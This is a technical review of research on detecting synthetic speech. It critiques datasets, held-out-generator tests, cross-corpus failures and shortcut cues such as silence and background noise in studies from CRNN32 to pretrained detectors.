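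Singh and colleagues conclude that CRNN32 outperforms the feature-based models, but CRNN32 had ten times as much training data and was tested on different clips. The mix of classes also put the feature-based models at a disadvantage. Three-quarters of their 600 training clips were synthetic, compared with about half of their test clips. Several of these models scored 75% in training by labeling every clip synthetic, then dropped to 49% in the test. A fair comparison would use the same training clips and the same test clips for both approaches.

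The bispectral features added little to the cepstral ones. In 2021 the best feature model scored 69.6% with bispectral features alone, 90.7% with cepstral features alone and 92.0% with both. This may be partly due to the formula. Both papers average the magnitude and the phase of the product separately, whereas AlBadawy and colleagues average the complex product. Magnitudes are never negative, so they cannot cancel out, and their average depends only on the strength of the three frequencies, which an ordinary spectrum already contains. If the code followed the printed formula, these studies did not really test the bicoherence.

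### What else could explain 98.1%

Singh and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of the 9,999 clips to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing. They had cut the recordings into short pieces, so pieces of the same recording may have ended up in both the training and test sets. The services' stock voices may also have appeared in both. CRNN32 may therefore have recognised some of these voices or recordings instead of anything common to synthetic speech.

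The human clips had also been recorded through a microphone in a room, and Mozilla's had gone through the collection's own processing, while the services delivered finished audio files. A classifier can easily detect such differences. In *Synthetic Speech Detection Using Neural Networks*, Reimao and Tzerpos (2021) played synthetic clips through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. A random forest, a fairly simple classifier, could tell the originals from the re-recorded versions with 99.86% accuracy. The recording path alone could therefore produce a figure as high as CRNN32's, though this doesn't prove that it did.

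In both studies, the mel spectrograms of human speech contained a strong component that the synthetic ones lacked. The researchers suggest that it came from the vocal tract, but a nearby microphone or a different recording level could have a similar effect.

Singh and colleagues included different accents, both sexes and noisy recordings to make the detector more robust. But they gave one score for the whole mixture and left tests by accent, gender and age to future work. A detector could score 98.1% overall and still do badly on one accent or one small service. For example, about 74 of the 2,000 test clips came from Replica AI, and CRNN32 made about 38 errors in total, so it could have missed half of Replica's clips with the same overall score. The paper breaks down the results by service for the version of the detector that names the source, but not for the one that only separates human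 from synthetic speech.

### How to test an unseen service

A better experiment would leave out one service at a time. A researcher with 360 clips from each of the three services, about as many as Replica AI supplied in 2021, could reserve 120 per service for testing and use the other 240 for training and tuning.

The first task is to match the recording paths of human and synthetic speech. Volunteers read a set of sentences, and the researcher requests the same sentences from each service. The researcher gives all the clips the same file format, volume and trimming, then plays them through one loudspeaker and records them with one microphone. The match is imperfect because the human voices pass through two microphones and the synthetic ones through only one, but both share the last and probably most noticeable step.

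To test Replica AI as an unseen service, the researcher trains one detector on 480 synthetic clips, 240 each from Natural Reader and Spik.AI. A control detector also trains on 480 synthetic clips, 160 from each of the three services. Both use the same human clips. The researcher sets each detector's threshold without using any test clips, then tests both detectors on the same 120 Replica clips and on human speakers new to both. Since both detectors had the same amount of training data, any large difference in how many Replica clips they miss should come from whether that data included Replica. The researcher then repeats the test for the other two services.

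The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Service tested | Missed by the control | Missed when the service was left out |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Reader | 2 of 120 (1.7%) | 6 of 120 (5%) |
| Spik.AI | 3 of 120 (2.5%) | 9 of 120 (7.5%) |
| Replica AI | 2 of 120 (1.7%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |

The average miss rate for left-out services, weighted by the number of clips from each service in the 2021 dataset, would be 8.3%, which would hide that the detector missed two-fifths of Replica's clips. The small differences in the first two rows might be due to chance, because a measured miss rate of 5% on 120 clips is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 10%. The researcher would also report how many human clips each detector flagged, because a detector can catch clips from every unseen service by flagging almost every clip it is given.

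A detector's accuracy can vary widely between speech generators. In the study by Borrelli and colleagues, a detector using features based on how well earlier samples of the waveform predict later ones was 74% accurate on the test part of ASVspoof 2019 LA. Its accuracy on individual generators ranged from 47% to 95%.

The 2021 feature model often mistook Natural Reader for Spik.AI, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the two services have similar engines. If so, excluding only one of them from training would make the test too easy. Researchers would have to exclude both, which would leave only one of the three services, Replica AI, for training. A useful experiment therefore needs more services. It could also test the original concern directly by training a detector only on well-known synthesizers and testing it on little-known ones.

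### The Fake-or-Real dataset

Reimao and Tzerpos (2019) had already built *FoR*, a dataset with a held-out generator, when Singh and Singh began. They collected about 87,000 synthetic clips in 33 voices, mostly from large companies' systems such as Amazon Polly, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and about 111,000 human clips from public speech corpora, TED Talks and YouTube.

APTLY lab hosts the Fake-or-Real (FoR) dataset in four versions. The first contains the files as collected. The second is balanced by class and gender, with a uniform volume and sampling rate. The third cuts these clips to two seconds, because the human clips had averaged 5.05 seconds and the synthetic ones 2.35, so a detector could have relied heavily on length to tell them apart. The fourth contains the two-second clips played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded with a microphone.

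In their 2021 experiments, Reimao and Tzerpos kept Google's WaveNet voices out of the training and validation data. They trained nine neural networks on four kinds of spectral image, as well as simpler classifiers on frequency content averaged over time. The best accuracy in each setting was:

| Recordings | Method | Familiar generators | Unseen WaveNet voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Neural networks | 99.96% | 92.00% |
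| Original | Averaged frequencies | 98.54% | 86.94% |
| Re-recorded | Neural networks | 99.63% | 91.42% |
| Re-recorded | Averaged frequencies | 95.05% | 85.78% |

On the original recordings, the best result was 4 errors per 10,000 clips with familiar generators and 800 per 10,000, or 92% accuracy, with the unseen one. The 92% is optimistic because it comes from the combination of network and input that did best on the unseen voices. A network called VGG16 with ordinary STFT spectrograms did best on familiar generators, but on the unseen voices STFT inputs did worst and constant-Q images did best. A developer who could test only on the familiar generators would have chosen STFT and got less than 92% on the unseen voices.

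Reimao and Tzerpos then moved 200 clips, about seven minutes of audio, from the test part to the training data. Accuracy rose to as much as 99.82%. Developers can apparently adapt a detector to a new generator quickly once they have some samples of its speech. But the networks may also have learned from the clips how that part of the dataset was recorded.

In the re-recording experiment, both the training and test clips had been played through a loudspeaker and captured by a microphone, so the results do not show how a detector trained on clean files would cope with re-recorded ones. Re-recording also changed which frequencies were most useful. Frequencies above 7.2 kHz separated the classes best on the originals, while the most useful region for the unseen voices after re-recording was around 140 Hz.

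For comparison, Reimao and Tzerpos asked 29 people to judge whether each of 20 clips was human or synthetic. The listeners were right 64.8% of the time and mistook about two in five synthetic clips for human speech.

Other researchers now use FoR to test detectors that were not trained on it. In *Speech DF Arena*, Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 14 datasets, including FoR. Among the detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, the best, which uses XLS-R, had an EER of 5.1% on FoR. AASIST had an EER of 21.6%, and RawNet2, a network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers, had 48.5%. Three commercial detectors had EERs of 0.5% to 1.4%, but their training data may have included FoR or speech from the same services.

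The leaderboard's overall ranking uses a pooled EER, which combines the scores from all datasets and applies one threshold. The best pooled EER in the 2025 paper was 3.0%. In July 2026, *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reported 1.454%, lower than any public system's. A detector can have a low pooled EER and still miss most of the synthetic speech from one service.

### ElevenLabs, Uberduck and the limits of a company's own detector

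In *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection*, Barrington, Barua and colleagues (2023) controlled for speaker and text. They used LJSpeech, which contains 13,100 recordings of one woman reading aloud, and generated the same sentences in a clone of her voice with ElevenLabs and Uberduck. They also used WaveFake, a dataset made by running her recordings through seven vocoders. A detector could not tell these sources apart by who was speaking or what she said, but it could still use traces of the original recording conditions.

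They compared three sets of features. The learned features came from TitaNet, a network that Nvidia trained to recognise speakers. The spectral ones were 20 general acoustic measurements, and the perceptual ones described pauses and loudness. With a linear classifier, the EERs were:

| Features | ElevenLabs | Uberduck | WaveFake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Spectral | 0.5% | 1.1% | 19.7% |
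| Perceptual | 24.9% | 47.2% | 48.5% |

Each classifier was trained and tested on the same generator, using another random 60/20/20 split. Even so, the last row shows that a clue can help with one generator but not another. Pauses and loudness helped somewhat to detect ElevenLabs clips but were almost useless for Uberduck clips. In a separate set of matching sentences, pauses took up 27% of the average human clip but only 14% of the average ElevenLabs clip. Pauses and loudness also failed on WaveFake, probably because a vocoder that reconstructs a recording keeps its pauses.

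Barrington and colleagues also tried a detector that ElevenLabs had designed to recognise only its own speech. They gave it 50 human and 50 ElevenLabs clips with added noise and compression, and it classified all 100 correctly. Their own best detector averaged 95.8% on such clips. But ElevenLabs' detector misclassified audio from Uberduck and WaveFake, though Barrington and colleagues give no error rate. Users may therefore mistake "not made by ElevenLabs" for "human".

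The paper's own detector did recognise Uberduck and WaveFake, but it had trained on both. The paper concludes that detectors can generalise to new synthesis methods, with some loss of accuracy as the methods become more diverse, but its experiments show that one detector can learn several generators at once, which is a different and easier task.

### Leaving out seven generators in turn

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, carried out the kind of rotation that the earlier studies lacked, though with published speech models instead of obscure services. Their detector is a set of small decision trees that looks for narrow peaks in the spectrum, which some generators leave when they convert a coarse representation into a waveform, and for broader changes in the sound over time. With all seven generators in the training data, its EER was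 0.021%. They then retrained it seven times, leaving out a different generator each time:

| Generator left out | EER |
|---|---|
| CosyVoice | 0.014% |
| Tortoise | 0.288% |
| Fish-Speech | 1.046% |
| ParlerTTS | 3.245% |
| StyleTTS2 | 3.845% |
| OpenVoice | 5.065% |
| MeloTTS | 6.747% |

The average for unseen generators is 2.893%, about 140 times the figure for familiar ones, but few of the individual results are close to it. CosyVoice was no harder to detect when it was unseen, presumably because other generators leave similar traces. A test with a single held-out generator, as in FoR, could have produced almost any result in this range.

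Liu and Liu took their human clips from ASVspoof 5 and LibriSeVoc, a dataset of human recordings and vocoded copies, and their synthetic clips from another collection, so the recording paths did not match. They also used the same human sources in training and testing, so the EERs don't measure how well the detectors work when the human speech is unfamiliar too.

A separate test did change the source of the human recordings. Liu and Liu tested their tree-based detector and four small neural networks, all trained on the original sources, without changing the thresholds. The neural networks caught 94% to 100% of the clips from each of four new generators, but they flagged 9% to 28% of 1,000 human recordings from LibriSpeech as synthetic. The tree-based detector flagged only 1.6% of these recordings, but it missed up to 17.5% of the clips from a new generator.

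## How do these networks perform outside the data they were trained on?

A network that makes few mistakes on the corpus it was trained on may do no better than guessing on another. Cross-corpus tests have shown this for both convolutional and recurrent detectors, though they seldom reveal the cause.

### Twelve detectors on In-the-Wild

In 2022, Müller and colleagues re-implemented twelve detectors from earlier papers. They trained all of them on the training and development parts of ASVspoof 2019 LA, then tested them on its test part, where most generators are unseen, and on In-the-Wild. They trained each version three times and averaged the results. On whole clips, eight of the networks had these EERs:

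| Network | Input | ASVspoof 2019 LA | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | constant-Q spectrogram | 6.4% | 65.6% |
| LCNN-LSTM | constant-Q spectrogram | 6.2% | 61.5% |
| Plain LSTM | constant-Q spectrogram | 7.2% | 53.7% |
| ResNet18 | constant-Q spectrogram | 6.6% | 49.8% |
| RawPC | waveform | 3.1% | 45.7% |
| CRNNSpoof | waveform | 15.7% | 44.5% |
| RawNet2 | waveform | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| RawGAT-ST | waveform | 1.2% | 37.2% |

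LCNN is the light convolutional network without the BiLSTM layers, and ResNet18 is an 18-layer convolutional network that first became popular for images. Some later papers, including *Continuous Learning of Transformer-based Audio Deepfake Detection* (Le, Teh and Tran, 2024), pair CRNNSpoof's 15.7% with 41.7% on In-the-Wild. But the 41.7% comes from a version that used four-second clips and had an EER of 19.6% on ASVspoof.

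A good result on ASVspoof is a poor predictor of the result on In-the-Wild. RawPC's EER was a fifth of CRNNSpoof's on ASVspoof, but RawPC did no better than CRNNSpoof on In-the-Wild.

Eight of the twelve networks used spectrograms, and Müller and colleagues tested each with three kinds of spectrogram and two clip lengths. Of these 48 combinations, 42 had an EER of 50% or more on In-the-Wild, so their scores were either uninformative or reversed. The highest EER, 91.1%, came from LCNN with log spectrograms and four-second clips. Reversing its scores would have given an EER of 8.9%, far below the best actual result in the study, 33.9% for RawNet2 on four-second clips. LCNN had therefore learned a difference between real and synthetic speech that also existed in the new recordings, but in the opposite direction.

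More training data of the same kind did not help. When Müller and colleagues added the ASVspoof test set to RawNet2's training data, its EER on In-the-Wild was 33.1%, almost unchanged. This more than doubled the number of generators and speakers, but every clip still derived from the VCTK recordings, which suggests that the narrow range of recordings was at least part of the problem. The added generators were also as old as the original ones, so newer generators might have helped.

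### Did the spectrogram, the clip length or the recurrent layers matter?

Constant-Q spectrograms gave the lowest EERs on ASVspoof, and at first sight they also did best on In-the-Wild. These are averages over the eight spectrogram-based networks, calculated from the published results on whole clips:

| Spectrogram | ASVspoof 2019 LA | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-Q | 7.4% | 55.7% |
| Log | 8.9% | 66.4% |
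| Mel | 15.2% | 67.6% |

But an average EER of 55.7% is only closer to the 50% expected from guessing. ResNet18 could not detect fakes with either type of spectrogram. Its EER was 49.8% with constant-Q spectrograms, so its scores carried almost no information. With log spectrograms the EER was 80.2%, which means the scores were strongly reversed and tended to rate fake speech as more genuine than real speech.

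The same caution applies to clip length. Müller and colleagues recommend using whole clips, because cutting or repeating clips to fill four seconds raised the average EER on In-the-Wild from 60.1% to 67.3%. The evidence for this recommendation is strong on ASVspoof. On In-the-Wild, however, RawNet2 and CRNNSpoof both did slightly better with four seconds, though random variation between training runs could easily produce differences that small.

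Recurrent layers seem to have helped on the familiar corpus, ASVspoof, but not on the new one, In-the-Wild. The fairest test compares LCNN with LCNN-LSTM, which share most of their design. LCNN-LSTM, the version with BiLSTM layers, had the lower EER on ASVspoof in five of the six combinations of spectrogram and clip length, and its average EER was 14.5%, compared with 17.8% for LCNN. On In-the-Wild, it had the lower EER in three combinations and the higher EER in the other three. Among the waveform networks, RawNet2 has a recurrent layer and RawGAT-ST does not, and their EERs on In-the-Wild were within one percentage point of each other.

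Small differences on In-the-Wild mean little, because the same network can perform very differently there each time it is trained. The plain LSTM was trained three times on the same clips from different random starting weights. Its EER had a standard deviation of 11.6 percentage points on In-the-Wild, compared with 0.3 on ASVspoof, the familiar corpus.

### Networks trained on Fake-or-Real

The same problem appears with other training data. *On the Generalizability of Two-dimensional Convolutional Neural Networks for Fake Speech Detection* (2022) describes CNNs trained only on the Fake-or-Real dataset (FoR). The researchers tested them on two sets of recordings whose fakes came from generators absent from the training data. The first was FoR's own test set. The second was a new dataset that combined genuine speech from TIMIT, an older corpus of read American English, with fakes from a text-to-speech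 system they chose for its speed and sound quality.

During validation, all the spectrogram types tested performed about equally well. On both test sets, accuracy tended to fall with every type. Mel-based inputs were the most robust overall, although they had been the worst in the ASVspoof experiments. The best input may therefore depend on the pair of corpora, and validation on familiar generators did not show which input to choose.

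RawNetLite, a more recent network of this kind, did no better than chance on one new corpus. *End-to-end Audio Deepfake Detection from RAW Waveforms* (Di Pierno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2025) describes the network, which applies convolutions to three seconds of waveform and passes the result to a bidirectional GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. After training on FoR, it had an EER of 0.29% on FoR and 50.2% on CodecFake, a dataset built around audio codecs. It accepted 86% of the genuine CodecFake clips but missed 89% of the fakes. Adding 12,800 clips from ASVspoof 2021 to the training data left the EER on CodecFake at 50.4%.

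The 0.29% may be too low, because the test may have included training clips. Di Pierno and colleagues say they set aside 6,400 FoR clips for testing, but their results cover 64,924, slightly more than the whole dataset as they describe it. The paper's headline figure for "out-of-distribution" data is an EER of 16.4% on ASVspoof 2021 and CodecFake combined. However, several of the training setups included thousands of clips from one or both of those datasets, so those setups do not test performance on an entirely new corpus.

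### Small networks on modern generators

In *The Generalization Gap*, García Martínez-Echevarría, Palacios and colleagues (2026) tested small detectors on speech newer than In-the-Wild, which dates from 2022. This helps show whether the earlier failures were specific to that dataset. They trained four networks on ASVspoof 2019 LA, using only clips of two to four seconds so that the networks could learn little from clip length. Three were residual CNNs, which have shortcuts between layers, with about 300,000 parameters each. The fourth was a larger one-class network, trained to group genuine clips close together and push synthetic ones away, so that anything far from the genuine group counts as synthetic. In theory, such a network should cope better with new generators because it depends less on what the known fakes sound like.

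The new test set was SONAR, a benchmark with 2,274 genuine clips and 6,803 synthetic ones from nine newer generators that the networks had not been trained on. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on genuine and synthetic clips, so random guessing gives 50% regardless of how many clips of each kind there are.

| Input and network | EER on ASVspoof test part | Balanced accuracy on SONAR | SONAR fakes missed | SONAR false alarms |
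|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, residual CNN | 12.5% | 49.7% | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| MFCC, residual CNN | 14.7% | 49.0% | 58.9% | 43.1% |
| CQCC, residual CNN | 10.5% | 49.1% | 18.4% | 83.4% |
| LFCC, one-class | 3.6% | 51.3% | 9.8% | 87.5% |

All four detectors were practically guessing. The spectrogram network labelled most clips genuine, while the one-class network labelled most of them synthetic. Because three-quarters of SONAR is synthetic, the one-class network still had an ordinary accuracy of 70.7%, but labelling every clip synthetic would give 75%. Different thresholds would not have made the detectors reliable, because they scored a random fake as more synthetic than a random genuine clip only 50% to 57% of the time.

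The one-class network flagged 87.5% of genuine clips as synthetic because SONAR's human recordings also came from unfamiliar sources. The new generators cannot cause false alarms on human speech, so they can't fully explain the networks' poor results. The test therefore does not show how well these networks would detect speech from modern generators if the genuine speech resembled their training data.

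The results on the ASVspoof test part help to fill this gap because its genuine recordings stay much the same. All four networks detected ten of its generators almost perfectly, although most were not in the training data. Their main failures were on two voice-conversion systems, A17 and A18. The spectrogram network caught about 5% of the A17 clips, and the one-class network caught 41%. A17 modifies the waveform of an existing recording directly instead of generating a new one with a conventional vocoder, so a detector that relies on vocoder traces would have little to detect. On A18, the one-class network caught about 95% of the clips, compared with 12% to 57% for the others. Its design helped with this difficult generator under familiar recording conditions, but not when the conditions also changed.

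*XMAD-Bench* (2025) reports similar results from a larger and more varied collection, with 668.8 hours of genuine and synthetic speech in seven languages. Its cross-domain tests use different speakers, generators and sources of genuine speech from those in training. Detectors often scored close to 100% on the familiar material, but some of the same models performed at about chance on the new material. Here too, the speakers and sources of genuine speech changed along with the generators, so the drop can't be attributed to the unseen generators alone.

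### High scores without a new generator

Other recent studies of CNNs and BiLSTMs report accuracies above 90%, but they tested the networks only on generators included in the training data. Their results therefore do not contradict the cross-corpus failures.

Rakhmatov and colleagues trained a small BiLSTM to sort clips into neutral human speech, emotional human speech and "robot" speech. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data, and the network was 93.4% accurate. But they don't name the speech generators, and nothing indicates that the test included any that were absent from training. They also describe a test with unknown generators, noise and codecs, and say that an adaptive add-on improved the results, but they give no figures.

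To reduce three classes to two, they grouped emotional human speech with the synthetic clips, so their EERs of 2.0% to 2.4% do not measure the detection of synthetic speech. A detector could score well on this test by recognising that a person sounded angry. The EERs are also hard to reconcile with the three-way classifier's results. It rejected 10% of the neutral human clips and mistook about 4% of the other clips for neutral human speech, both well above 2.4%.

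*Audio Deepfake Generation and Detection using Deep Learning for Digital Forensic Analysis* (Alnaqbi and Ikuesan, 2026) compares CNNs, LSTMs, BiLSTMs and hybrids. The researchers made fakes with five kinds of generator and also used two public datasets, one of them ASVspoof 2021. On clips from Coqui TTS, an open text-to-speech system, a CNN was the most accurate at 93%, while the LSTM and BiLSTM stayed below 90%. On clips from each of the other four kinds of generator, most or all of the networks scored 100%. A hybrid that included a BiLSTM also scored 100% on both public datasets.

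Alnaqbi and Ikuesan conclude that hybrids generalise better, but they report no test on a held-out generator or on a corpus not used for training. They acknowledge that unseen generators may still affect performance. Their own dataset has a more basic problem. They say they generated its "real" clips with Coqui TTS and other methods, then made the fakes by altering those clips or using other generators. If that description is correct, the networks learned to tell one kind of machine-made speech from another, and the 93% does not measure how well they distinguish human voices from synthetic ones.

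Bhroge, Mane and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM for Deepfake Voice Detection*, report 100% accuracy for a CNN-BiLSTM hybrid on a public Kaggle dataset and interpret it as "excellent generalization". But that score is for the training and validation clips. They set aside a test set but give no score for it, and none of the data came from a new speech generator.

They had cut the recordings into one-second pieces, so pieces of the same recording may have ended up in both training and validation, as in the CRNN32 study. They also balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates new examples by blending existing ones. They describe doing this before training and validation. If they also did it before dividing the data, some validation examples may have been blends of training clips.

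The size of the validation set is uncertain too. The paper reports 2,000 clips, but the three other networks all scored exactly 84.62%. No whole number of correct answers out of 2,000 gives that percentage, but 11 out of 13 does. If the validation set was anywhere near that small, a perfect score on it would be weak evidence that a network can detect speech from even familiar generators.

### Pretrained detectors and the limits of In-the-Wild

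Larger models and more training data have reduced the errors on In-the-Wild. In 2024, Le and colleagues took a transformer that had learned to recognise everyday sounds from labelled recordings and trained it on about 900,000 genuine clips and 1.4 million synthetic clips from 53 generation systems. Its EER was 4.1% on ASVspoof 2019 LA. On In-the-Wild its EER was 27.8%, which was lower than that of any of the twelve older detectors but still too high for practical use.

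In a second experiment, the EER before adaptation was 31.1% on In-the-Wild and 93.0% on the test part of FoR. The detector had been trained on more than two million clips, yet its scores on FoR were almost completely reversed. Le and colleagues then used 0.1% of In-the-Wild, about 32 clips, to train a small classifier, which labelled another 5% of the dataset for retraining the main model. The EER on the whole of In-the-Wild fell to 8.0%. That test included the clips used for adaptation and others cut from the same recordings, so the result shows how quickly a detector can adapt to one collection but doesn't show how well it would do on a new one.

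Detectors built on self-supervised speech models do better without such adjustment. Schäfer and Steinebach, in *Reality Check* (2026), compared five detectors trained on ASVspoof 5. They tested them on In-the-Wild and on SocialDF, a 2025 collection of videos that comes almost entirely from Instagram. For SocialDF, the EERs below use the average score over the whole recording:

| Detector | Parameters | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | SocialDF |
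|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R with AASIST | 318 million | 7.4% | 10.6% | 38.1% |
| Nes2Net | 316 million | 5.9% | 13.7% | 42.9% |
| Whisper-based | 7.7 million | 25.9% | 22.9% | 50.6% |
| AASIST alone | 0.3 million | 25.3% | 26.1% | 38.9% |
| RawNet3 | 15.5 million | 38.8% | 62.1% | 49.8% |

Nes2Net also uses a large pretrained speech model, and the Whisper-based detector uses part of OpenAI's speech-recognition system. Adding XLS-R to AASIST cut the EER from 26.1% to 10.6% on In-the-Wild but made almost no difference on SocialDF, so results from only one of these datasets could mislead readers about how much pretraining helps.

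SocialDF may not be the better test of audio detectors, however. It includes video deepfakes, and if some of them have an altered picture but a genuine voice, a detector would be right to call the audio genuine. Schäfer and Steinebach also used software to separate the speech from music and other sounds, which may have added traces of its own. They suggest that newer fakes and processing by social media platforms may explain the high error rates, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. As with In-the-Wild, the generators are unnamed, so nobody can confirm that they were absent from the training data.

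Even the 10.6% EER on In-the-Wild depends on a threshold chosen using the test labels. At that threshold, the XLS-R detector would be 89.4% accurate, because both error rates would be 10.6%. The paper reports 74.1%, which is inconsistent with its own EER. With the threshold that suited ASVspoof 5, the detector's accuracy was 81.6%. This threshold accepted more clips as genuine, so most of the extra errors were missed fakes. Given the number of clips in each class, the detector must have missed at least 31% of the fakes. Zhou and Wang's detector had a similar EER but erred in the opposite direction, flagging genuine clips as fake. Users therefore can't tell from a low EER on In-the-Wild which kind of mistake to expect.

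In-the-Wild has two further weaknesses as a benchmark. Its fake clips average 5.2 seconds and its genuine clips 3.7, so a detector that associates longer clips with synthetic speech has an advantage. Researchers have also used the same clips for four years, and Schäfer and Steinebach cite six earlier papers that tested detectors on them. Any developer who has used results on In-the-Wild to choose between versions of a detector has tuned that detector to the benchmark.

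## Which accidental clues do detectors learn from their training data?

The reversed scores of some detectors on In-the-Wild suggest shortcut learning. This happens when a detector learns to rely on a clue that separates human from synthetic speech in one dataset by accident, usually because of how the clips were recorded, cut or processed. Shortcut learning is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements of the people questioning it.

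### Silence in ASVspoof 2019 LA

The best-documented accidental clue in synthetic-speech detection is silence. In the test part of ASVspoof 2019 LA, genuine clips begin with a median of 0.77 seconds of silence, compared with 0.05 seconds for synthetic clips (Elabid and Arar, 2026, *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*). Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim silence from their training recordings because silence of arbitrary length makes training harder, so the finished systems produce little of it.

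In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on only the length of each clip's opening silence. On the test part, where most generators were absent from training, its EER was 15.1%, slightly better than the 15.7% that CRNNSpoof later achieved with the whole waveform. The EER was 31.1% on the development part, whose generators also appear in training, so the length of the silence was a more useful clue for the mostly unseen generators than for the familiar ones.

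They then trained three larger networks on constant-Q spectrograms, with and without the silence at both ends. In a third version, the networks received random 2.4-second excerpts, which often miss the start and end of a clip. The EERs on the test part were:

| Network | Whole clips | Silence trimmed | Random excerpts, untrimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% | 24.7% |
| CNN with recurrent layers | 7.5% | 26.3% | 20.0% |
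| BiLSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% | 19.1% |

Without reliable access to the silence, all of these networks did worse than the one given only the silence's length. RawNet2's performance dropped less, but its EER still rose from 3.6% to 15.5%.

The CNN trained on trimmed clips still recognised familiar generators almost perfectly, with an EER of only 0.7% on the development part, but it lost much of its ability to recognise new ones. Detectors may therefore achieve a low EER on the unseen generators of ASVspoof 2019 LA partly because most of these generators leave out the same silence. Shortening clips can also raise the error rate by removing silence rather than speech, which may be one reason detectors with four-second inputs did worse on this dataset.

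### Training and testing with and without silence

Elabid and Arar tested whether pretrained detectors have the same weakness. They used WavLM Base, a speech model from Microsoft with 12 transformer layers, left its weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer. To trim a clip, they removed everything at either end that was more than 40 decibels quieter than its loudest part. These are the EERs for one version of the classifier on layer 4:

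| Training clips | Test clips | ASVspoof 2019 LA | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | Untrimmed | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| Untrimmed | Trimmed | 7.8% | 17.6% |
| Trimmed | Untrimmed | 5.4% | 16.9% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 6.0% | 15.1% |

The first two rows describe the same detector, and removing the silence from its test clips made its EER on ASVspoof five times as high. Across all layers, the EER rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points. For detectors trained on trimmed clips, trimming the test clips changed the EER by at most 4.1 points. Choosing a different layer would not avoid the problem, because Elabid and Arar could estimate the length of the opening silence about equally well from every layer.

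In-the-Wild reverses the pattern in ASVspoof, with a median opening silence of 0.24 seconds for fake clips and zero for genuine ones. A detector that learned to associate silence with human speech should improve once the silence is removed, but trimming only the test clips changed the EER by at most 1.1 points at any layer. Trimming the training clips as well lowered the EER at most layers, though the improvement at layer 4 could be due to the particular speakers in the dataset. Silence seems to explain much of these detectors' success on ASVspoof but little of their failure on In-the-Wild.

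The effect also depends on the generator. A10 is a text-to-speech system whose acoustic model produces no silence at the start or end of a clip. Trimming silence from both training and test clips raised the detectors' EER on A10 from about 3–4.5% to 20–29%. The same trimming made A17, the voice-conversion system, slightly easier to detect. Voice conversion modifies an existing recording and can keep its silence, so silence had probably never helped detectors identify A17.

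Trimming all the silence without cutting into speech is also hard. After trimming at 40 decibels, a classifier that used only the remaining silence still had an EER of 33–36%, clearly better than guessing. A stricter threshold of 15 decibels removed more than half of the typical genuine test clip, possibly including breaths and quiet speech.

### Can silence be real evidence?

A rise in the error rate after trimming does not prove that the detector had been using a false clue, because trimming removes both the length of the silence and the sounds within it. Müller and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that recorded silence contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a generator may fail to imitate. They consider it legitimate to use these traces and object only to the difference in length, which they would remove by giving real and synthetic speech similar amounts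 of silence. Anyone can change the length of a silence with an audio editor, but realistic background noise takes more effort.

Salvi, Balcha and colleagues (2024), in *Listening Between the Lines*, tested how much evidence lies outside the voice. They used a noise-removal program to split each clip into speech and background, then trained one RawNet2 detector on whole clips, one on the speech and one on the background. On ASVspoof 2019 LA, the background detector did best. It ranked a random pair of genuine and synthetic clips correctly 93% of the time, compared with 87% for whole clips and 86% for speech alone. They also tested the three detectors on other datasets, without retraining them. The figures are balanced accuracies:

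| Test data | Whole clip | Speech only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | 82% | 81% | 83% |
| Fake-or-Real | 53% | 54% | 71% |
| In-the-Wild | 53% | 53% | 69% |
| ADD 2022 | 48% | 44% | 54% |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that most of the useful information is in the background. The first row only weakly supports this, because the three accuracies are almost equal, and with a second separation program the background detector ranked clips barely better than the speech detector did. The results on Fake-or-Real and In-the-Wild are more convincing, because a clue that existed only in the VCTK recordings behind ASVspoof would not have helped there.

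But a clue can transfer between datasets without coming from speech synthesis. The detector may have learned the room noise in human recordings, as CRNN32 may have done, and someone could then defeat it by playing a fake through a loudspeaker or mixing in noise. The "background" may also include parts of the voice, because it consists of whatever the program did not classify as speech. For example, the program might put a synthetic voice's unnatural high frequencies in the background. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the clue is fragile, since MP3 compression reduced the background detector's accuracy by 15% and barely affected the speech detector.

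### Silence and watermarks in other datasets

FakeAVCeleb, a popular dataset of about 21,000 real and manipulated videos, has the opposite fault to ASVspoof. Boldisor and colleagues found that videos with both fake pictures and fake sound begin with a short silence that real videos lack. *DeepFake Doctor* (Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach, 2025) examined each type of manipulation and found the silence in every type that includes fake audio. All of this audio comes from a single text-to-speech system, so a detector could do very well on the dataset by recognising one quirk of that system.

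A detector that learned from ASVspoof to treat silence as a sign of human speech would be misled by FakeAVCeleb, and one that learned the opposite from FakeAVCeleb would be misled by ASVspoof. Supervised detectors do use the clue in FakeAVCeleb, while methods that train only on real videos cannot learn it. Klemt and colleagues found that the way developers choose training excerpts, such as starting each one at a random point in the video, strongly affects how much a detector relies on the silence. In DeepSpeak v1, a newer dataset with voices cloned by ElevenLabs, they found similar amounts of opening silence in real and fake videos, except among the shortest silences.

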